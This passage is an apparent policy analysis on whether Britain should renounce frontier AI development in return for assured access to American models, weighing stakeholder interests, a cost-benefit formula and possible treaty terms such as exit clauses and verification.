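*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), the ai@cam policy brief from Cambridge that warned of "managed dependence", puts great weight on that practice. It argues that a country cannot "bank" AI capabilities for later, because models improve through use and researchers without users lose touch with practical problems. By this argument, a right to build frontier AI would lose much of its value if Britain never used it. Giving up that right would then be a smaller loss than it seems, provided that British developers could keep working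 just below the frontier.

The Cambridge brief examines which layers of the industry, from chips and data to models and applications, give Britain an advantage. According to the brief, national security and essential democratic processes may need domestic control, but most other uses don't. Its main proposal is for the government to act as an "anchor customer", a large and reliable early buyer for British suppliers. Only 15% of the £19.2 billion that the public sector spent with its 150 largest suppliers went to fully British firms, according to *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* by IPPR, a centre-left think tank. The share was 42% before IPPR excluded resellers of foreign products and firms with foreign owners or largely foreign workforces.

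Favouring British suppliers could mean paying more for worse products. The brief itself mentions Tract, a British AI company that closed after two years. Its founders called the home market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". A guaranteed government customer would give such companies revenue but might also protect some that deserve to fail.

The government's position in April was close to the Cambridge one. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain should do a few things so well that other countries could never cut it out, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Her list was broad, though, and included frontier research, companies, computing power and skills.

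### Scale through partnership

The Tony Blair Institute, which opposes a British race to train frontier models, expects that fewer than five countries will be able to afford the most advanced ones by 2030, when some may cost as much as $100 billion to train. It thinks Britain would gain more from using AI in public services and business, and cites an estimate that AI could save the public sector £10 billion a year by the end of this parliament and £34 billion a year by the end of the next.

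The Tony Blair Institute used to want much more. Its 2023 report, *A New National Purpose*, called for ten times the planned increase in public computing and for Britain to lead the world in developing AI safely. The institute has since changed its position because the cost of competing has risen so quickly. A newer paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), says leaders "cannot opt out" of the AI revolution, meaning that governments must use AI, which they could do without training a frontier model.

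The institute published its infrastructure plan in July 2025, almost a year before the order against Anthropic. More British data centres would not have protected Britain from that order. The government doesn't seem to have examined the reach of American law closely. According to Computer Weekly, a minister, Ian Murray, said in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what the US Cloud Act means for government data. The act covers American access to data held abroad.

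Industry also favours partnership. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* argues that no single country can control the whole technology supply chain, and it opposes rules that judge suppliers by nationality. It estimates that a proposed EU cloud law could cost Britain £19.55 billion to £22.34 billion over five years if the law shut British firms out of its highest tiers. techUK's members include large American companies, which would lose business if Britain adopted similar rules.

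IPPR's *Locked in*, published on 11 November, describes two camps in the debate. One wants Britain to accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can, and the other wants it to rely on a wider range of countries and build technology that others need. IPPR doubts that Britain could control an essential part of the supply chain alone, and recommends pooling its leverage with other middle powers. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also advises ministers to combine national strengths with alliances.

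But Britain has more to gain from this alliance than it can contribute. IPPR itself finds that British strengths such as chip design offer little bargaining power, and that other middle powers have more. The Netherlands and South Korea would be risking ASML's and Samsung's American business partly to protect British access to Claude. Britain would need to offer them something in return, and its best offer is probably AISI's testing.

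### Limits on development itself

A smaller group wants to restrict what anyone may build. The campaign group ControlAI has asked parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, arguing that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would endanger national and global security. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, including the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith. In November 2026 a Commons committee report introduced by the Labour MP Liam Byrne also discussed limits on development.

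The campaign is limited by jurisdiction, because Parliament can regulate companies that train or sell models in Britain but not a training run in Texas. Supporters reply that a domestic law would make Britain more credible when it asks other countries for the same, as Burnham is now asking the G20. Still, a promise by Britain alone would not satisfy the campaigners, who fear the models that OpenAI and Anthropic are building, so they have much more reason to support a universal cap.

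### Could Britain be sovereign without frontier AI?

British documents define "sovereignty" in different ways, and the definitions affect what each side could accept. The last two columns below are inferences from those definitions. A narrow promise binds only the state and British-owned companies, while a broad one binds everyone in Britain.

| Source | What sovereignty means | Narrow promise | Broad promise |
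|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Science and Technology | Enough influence over AI to meet national goals and withstand pressure | Compatible, if access is secure | Doubtful |
| ai@cam | Capacity to develop, control and govern AI by national priorities | Compatible, if smaller models are allowed | Incompatible |
| Kendall, April 2026 | Being indispensable in a few technologies | Compatible, unless frontier models are one of them | Incompatible |
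| IPPR | Ability to control and shape the technology a country relies on | Compatible, if Britain gains a say over the builders | Doubtful |
| Williamson | Some AI that needs nobody's permission | Compatible, if smaller models are allowed | Possibly compatible |

Williamson's definition is the least demanding, because a modest model in a British data centre would meet it. The council's is the hardest to apply, because it sets no minimum level of influence. A minister could claim to have met it after signing a good access agreement, and an opponent could deny it after the next American order.

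According to ITPro, an industry taskforce called Project Sovereign AI Leadership wants the government to grade AI uses by how much control each needs, at every layer from data centres to applications. Before Britain promised anything, negotiators could use the grades to decide which models it had to hold on its own machines. Grades for defence would be harder to agree, because the armed forces might want the highest one for nearly everything.

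### Who would gain and who would lose?

The Treasury has the clearest reason to like a narrow promise, because a British frontier laboratory would cost roughly £2.1 billion a year. It would rather support smaller companies with other uses. The Chancellor, John Healey, said in December that every pound spent on defence "must work twice", by equipping the armed forces and by helping British business, according to the Cabinet Office. The Treasury was similarly sceptical of the Black Arrow rocket in the 1960s. But Treasury officials would probably object if the deal also obliged Britain to buy a fixed amount of American AI.

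The armed forces and intelligence agencies want access to the best American models and some they can run themselves. They are already paying for specialised tools. In November the Sovereign AI Fund and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, a start-up that builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*. A promise about general-purpose frontier models would hardly affect such work. The armed forces and agencies would object much more to inspectors counting the chips at defence sites.

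Google DeepMind has no public position on renunciation. It would almost certainly oppose a broad promise, which could end its Gemini work in London, but it might quite like a narrow one, because British-owned rivals could no longer train at the frontier and their researchers would be easier to hire. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain in the same way, while Ineffable Intelligence and its investors, including the state, might have to give up their most ambitious plans.

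Communities with AI Growth Zones care more about construction and the promised jobs (about 3,000 per zone on average) than about who owns a model. A ban on frontier training would not cancel a data centre that mainly ran finished models, which is called inference. Investors might still hesitate if a treaty limited how many chips they could install, so local leaders would probably want an explicit exemption for inference.

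Writers, musicians and film-makers have a separate grievance, because developers have trained models on their work without paying. *Creative Sovereignty* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) argues that Britain shouldn't give up control of its "collective creativity" for the sake of progress. A promise not to train frontier models in Britain would do nothing about copying abroad. Creative industries would gain more from rules that made every developer selling in Britain pay for a licence. They defeated the planned copyright exception, which suggests that they can beat the AI companies in Westminster.

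### Parties and voters

At the 2024 election, none of the main parties proposed giving up frontier AI. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models but has not yet introduced them. The Conservatives, who had founded AISI and resisted early legislation, promised more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering all sectors, and the Greens wanted precautionary rules aligned with Europe's. Reform UK campaigned mostly on other subjects.

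Those programmes predate the American order of June 2026, and politicians in more than one party now worry about dependence. Darren Jones, the former Labour minister, wrote the foreword to IPPR's report and wants Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea to "make ourselves indispensable together". That would be hard to reconcile with Britain giving up frontier AI unless the whole group agreed to it.

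The British public favours tighter restrictions on powerful AI than government policy does. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% (plus or minus about two percentage points) supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than" humans. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

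A larger survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in March 2025, found similar views. Of the 3,513 people questioned across the United Kingdom, about 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the institutes' previous survey.

YouGov's 60% is weak evidence that voters would accept giving up frontier AI. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and "smarter than human" suggests something far more frightening than the next version of a chatbot. Voters who want to slow AI down could also support a ban, which would apply to everyone, but resent a bargain that let American companies carry on while Britain stopped. No pollster appears to have asked the public whether Britain should give up the right to build frontier AI in return for guaranteed access to it.

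## On what terms would accepting make sense for Britain?

Britain has to weigh how much a deal would improve its access to frontier AI against the value of keeping the right to build its own, and nobody can measure either. On the invented numbers below, refusing is the better choice only if Britain has at least about a one-in-four chance of reaching the frontier alone. Its real chance is probably well below that, which also gives other governments little reason to offer much in return for its promise not to try.

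### When is accepting worth it?

Britain gains by accepting if:

(r₁ − r₀) × A + S + I > the larger of 0 and (p × F − C)

The left side is what the deal adds. *A* is the value of access to the best foreign models over the life of the deal. *r₁* is the chance that access lasts if Britain accepts, and *r₀* is the chance that it lasts if Britain refuses. Britain already has access, so only the increase from *r₀* to *r₁* counts. *S* covers side benefits, such as free computing or a lower risk of an AI disaster, and *I* covers any influence Britain gains over the builders.

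The right side is what Britain gives up. *p* is its chance of reaching the frontier on its own, *F* is the extra gain from a British frontier model beyond what access provides, and *C* is the cost of trying. The right side is never below zero, because Britain could keep the right to build and not use it.

As an illustration, suppose r₁ is 0.9, r₀ is 0.75, A is 100, F is 150, C is 20, and S and I are both 0. The deal adds 0.15 × 100 = 15. Trying alone is worth 150p − 20 on average, which equals 15 when p is 35/150, or about 0.23. If Britain thinks its chances are better than that, it should refuse.

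If one unit means £1 billion over ten years, C is roughly the cost of a British laboratory at £2.1 billion a year. A is £10 billion a year, which is what the Tony Blair Institute expects AI to save in public services by the end of this parliament. This figure for A is generous, since most of those services don't need the newest model. C is probably too low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) projects that a single frontier training run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue.

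| Change to the numbers | What the deal adds | Britain should refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.23 |
| C rises to 60 | 15 | 0.50 |
| r₁ falls to 0.8 | 5 | 0.17 |
| r₁ falls to 0.6 | −15 | Any value |

In the last row, giving up the option to build makes access less secure than before, so the deal would make sense only if side benefits or influence were worth more than 15. Access could easily become less secure in this way. CNAS advised Washington to offer access partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own, and once Britain had promised not to build, Washington would no longer have that reason to offer it.

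Economists call this a hold-up problem. One side makes a commitment that is hard to undo, and the other then reopens the terms. This happened to Britain after the Second World War, when the United States cut it off from the atomic bomb project its scientists had joined.

Britain did better with the F-35 fighter. It had put about $2 billion into the aircraft's development, but in 2006 the Americans were still reluctant to share the technology it needed to operate and upgrade the plane independently. Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, warned that Britain would not buy the F-35 without that technology. He signed the next agreement that December, after Washington gave assurances. He could make the threat because Britain had not yet committed to buying.

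The builders' incentives could also change for a reason unrelated to Britain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in advance that whoever develops superintelligence will share the benefits. Both might sign because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one had won, it would no longer have a reason to share. Similarly, a cautious British government might prefer secure access to a gamble even if p were a little above 0.23, but it would have to ask why the access would stay secure once the builders were far ahead.

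The formula also treats p as fixed, which makes the option look less valuable than it is. Suppose p is 0.05 today, so that trying now would lose money on average, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a cheaper training method raises it to 0.5 within five years. Trying would then be worth 55, so waiting is worth about 5.5. The original deal, worth 15, is still better than waiting, but the weaker deal in the third row, worth 5, is not.

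### Why would anyone pay?

At a p of 0.05 the promise costs Britain very little, and the other side can work that out too.

Governments have bargained with this kind of restraint before. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies countries that used the threat of building nuclear weapons to win concessions from the United States. A country with a primitive programme can't make a credible threat, while one with a very advanced programme can't credibly promise to stop. Countries did best in between, at around the point where they could produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. During the Cold War, Japan pressed for the return of Okinawa by threatening to keep its civil nuclear programme free of restrictions. In 2003, Libya traded away its centrifuges for relief from sanctions.

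For AI, the equivalent of a plutonium plant might be a computing cluster big enough for a frontier run and a team that has completed one. Britain has some of the people but no such cluster, so it falls short of Volpe's middle range. Ministers could build a programme to trade it away, but they would be spending billions on a bluff. Volpe also warns that some of these threats brought a damaging backlash, and Britain is badly placed to risk one because its government runs on American software.

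Ukraine did get compensation for giving up nuclear weapons it could not readily use. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with well over a thousand strategic warheads, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. The compensation was American money, Russian fuel for Ukraine's power stations and, in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain. The United States paid because it feared where the warheads might end up. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, and Ukraine had no way to make anyone enforce the assurances.

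Nobody fears a British AI model in that way, so Britain would have to sell other things along with its promise.

Britain's acceptance would set a precedent. If a rich country with a nuclear arsenal and some of the world's best AI researchers gave up frontier AI, the builders would find it easier to ask Japan, South Korea or Saudi Arabia to do the same. But those countries would also ask for whatever Britain got, so the builders would want to give Britain little, or at least keep the terms secret.

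Britain could also offer to restrict Google DeepMind's London researchers. China might value this, since it would slow an American company a little. The United States would probably prefer an assurance that Britain will leave DeepMind alone.

AISI already attracts partners. In October Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain, and the two governments agreed to share more information, including through Five Eyes channels, and to explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Canada offers research and co-operation in return, but it has no frontier model to share, and the countries that have one need AISI less.

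Diplomatic support may be worth more. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation, NDTV Profit reported. Praise is easy to give, but Smith's endorsement might help Britain bring hesitant governments into an agreement during its G20 presidency. Britain also has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises the possibility that breaches of an AI treaty would be brought before the Council, where Britain could veto any resolution to punish them.

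If Britain agrees not to build frontier AI, it should keep the power to regulate the models sold there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place with no frontier developer that can still influence how companies deploy models, through its market, regional standing or regulation. None of these requires the ability to train a model. A treaty that also stopped Britain from regulating would take away influence it could otherwise keep.

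Britain could also put off choosing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea delaying and hedging between Washington and Beijing, because siding firmly with either would risk retaliation from the other. South Korea can do this because both need its technology, whereas Britain depends mainly on the United States and makes little that either power needs. Delay would also weaken Britain's bargaining position if Google kept moving DeepMind's work to California.

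### What should Britain ask for?

| Term | Who could grant it |
|---|---|
| Assured access | The US government and each developer |
| Weights on British soil | The developer that owns them, with the US government's permission |
| A seat in verification | The United States, and China if it takes part |
| An exemption for DeepMind's London staff | The governments that sign (Alphabet decides whether the jobs stay) |
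| A review date | All the signatories |
| A right of exit | All the signatories |

No American president can bind the next one for long. In 2002 George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date but let either side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Britain should therefore make its promise not to build frontier AI conditional on access to the leading models. The AI treaty could suspend the promise automatically if Britain lost that access for more than 30 days in a year. June's 18-day cut-off would not have triggered this clause, but a second one that year might have.

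The treaty would also have to define access. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a treaty that guaranteed access to "commercially available" models might not have covered it. A better clause would entitle British public bodies to any model within, say, three months of its first release to a private American customer. The US government would probably resist this for the models with the strongest cyber abilities.

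Holding the weights in Britain would improve r₁ more than any clause about access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a group of allies could set up a central project to train the model and transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country. These recipients could adapt the model and sell access locally. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous abilities. The paper compares this with a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to nuclear power stations. As with Polaris, Britain would also need a right to later versions.

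A seat in verification would give Britain early knowledge of what the builders were doing, but Britain would probably have to ask for one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) frames verification as a question of how the United States and China would check on each other. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, those two countries run the executive council and supply the auditors who sit inside high-risk organisations. The council may admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", and every member would get a representative on the body that helps decide which research to forbid. AISI's testers would give Britain a reasonable claim to a larger role, but China might then ask for a seat for a friendly state.

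The same draft shows how a treaty could easily apply to DeepMind. It would forbid members to host, fund or supervise prohibited research, and is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third, which is much like the situation of a Gemini researcher in London. Medical and scientific AI would remain legal.

If Britain could not get an exemption for the Gemini staff, it should ask for money to support them. MIRI's team points to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. DeepMind's British company spent about £1 billion on staff and related costs in 2024, so supporting the Gemini researchers for a year or two would cost at most that much annually.

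The review date and the right of exit matter because Britain's prospects could change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a term of five years with a possible two-year extension. The important part for Britain is what happens by default when the term ends. The builders have to keep Britain satisfied if the treaty ends unless everyone renews it, but not if it continues unless everyone agrees to end it.

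The paper also recommends letting a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the other members would have time to respond to a rival outside the treaty. Britain should insist on an exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The clause should also list the events that justify leaving, including loss of access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't list any, and governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

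If Britain left the agreement, it would still have to build the capacity to train frontier models. It couldn't power a frontier cluster at home before the 2030s, and it would have to buy the chips from companies in the country it had just fallen out with. To make a threat to leave at all believable, Britain would need to keep a team training models just below the limit and have an option on computing capacity somewhere like Norway. It should negotiate both before signing.

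### A universal cap

A cap would stop the frontier from moving, so Britain would have a better chance of catching up if it stayed outside. The United States and China would not allow that. MIRI's team expects a deal between those two alone to fail within a couple of years as the next country caught up. Britain's promise not to build frontier AI would finally matter to them, so Britain could ask for the most in return under a cap.

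Britain would mainly gain S, the lower risk of disaster. If a disaster would cost Britain a year's national income, about £3 trillion, each percentage point off its probability is worth £30 billion. If newer models would have raised national income by 0.5% in each of ten years, giving them up would cost about £150 billion, so the cap would have to cut the risk by five points to break even. MIRI's paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A disaster on that scale would cost far more than one year's income, which strengthens the case for a cap. Anyone who believes even the lower figure and thinks a cap would halve it should therefore accept, while ministers who put the risk at 1% should refuse.

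Britain should bargain over the details. MIRI's draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would therefore have to cover Isambard-AI and many smaller university clusters, though the draft allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites. Britain should also be cautious about asking for an easy exit, because every other member would get one too.

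### An allied club

An allied club is the best of the three designs for Britain, which should accept most versions of it. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members keep the right to build, so the right side of the inequality disappears. Britain then gains if joining improves its access at all and the benefits exceed the fees.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a closer arrangement, in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier AI together. Their partnership could eventually absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects. Britain would give up building alone, contribute AI talent and its intelligence ties, and own part of the shared project. The paper expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others, who could object or withdraw. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American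 security.

If Britain got weights at home and r₁ rose to 0.95, the deal would add 20 and Britain should join unless p were above about 0.27. The danger is hold-up, since Britain would already have paid and moved its people by the time it wanted to object. It should therefore get the terms on weights in writing before paying for each stage, as Drayson did. The allies could threaten to start their own project, but the paper calls this a second-best alternative and doubts that countries which rely on American protection would go through with it.

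A club also has a diplomatic drawback. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that clubs of advanced states risk widening global inequality, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear regime. Britain would be one of the advantaged states while asking the rest of the G20 to trust it.

### A duopoly

If only the United States and China kept building frontier AI, Britain should refuse unless refusing would mean losing the access it already has. The two countries would be restraining themselves for each other's benefit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American restraint would serve American interests, above all by avoiding a preventive war with a near-equal rival. Britain poses no threat of preventive war, so it could not expect the same restraint towards it.

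Britain could ask leading states to promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, which would help protect Trident. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses such a promise. But it could cover only the technologies people can foresee today, and by the time someone invented another, Britain would be too far behind to object effectively.

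Access would probably be no more secure than it is now. China might object to sharing weights with an American ally. If the deal doesn't make access more secure (r₁ = r₀), Britain gains nothing from it and should keep its option to build frontier AI, even if that option is nearly worthless.

The builders could still get Britain to sign by making refusal worse. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied how the United States stopped West Germany from getting the bomb between 1954 and 1969, and concluded that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as offer security guarantees. In the formula, such a threat lowers r₀. Suppose Washington made clear that Britain would have only a 0.5 chance of keeping access if it refused the deal, and a 0.7 chance if it accepted. Accepting would then add 20, and Britain would sign, even though its chance of keeping access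 would be lower than the 0.75 it started with.

In that position Britain should offer the narrowest promise the other parties would accept, covering only British-owned developers and only training runs near the frontier as it moves. The promise should expire after five years unless Parliament renewed it. Britain should also get a separate agreement with Washington on access, because China would have little reason to care whether the Americans kept their word to London.
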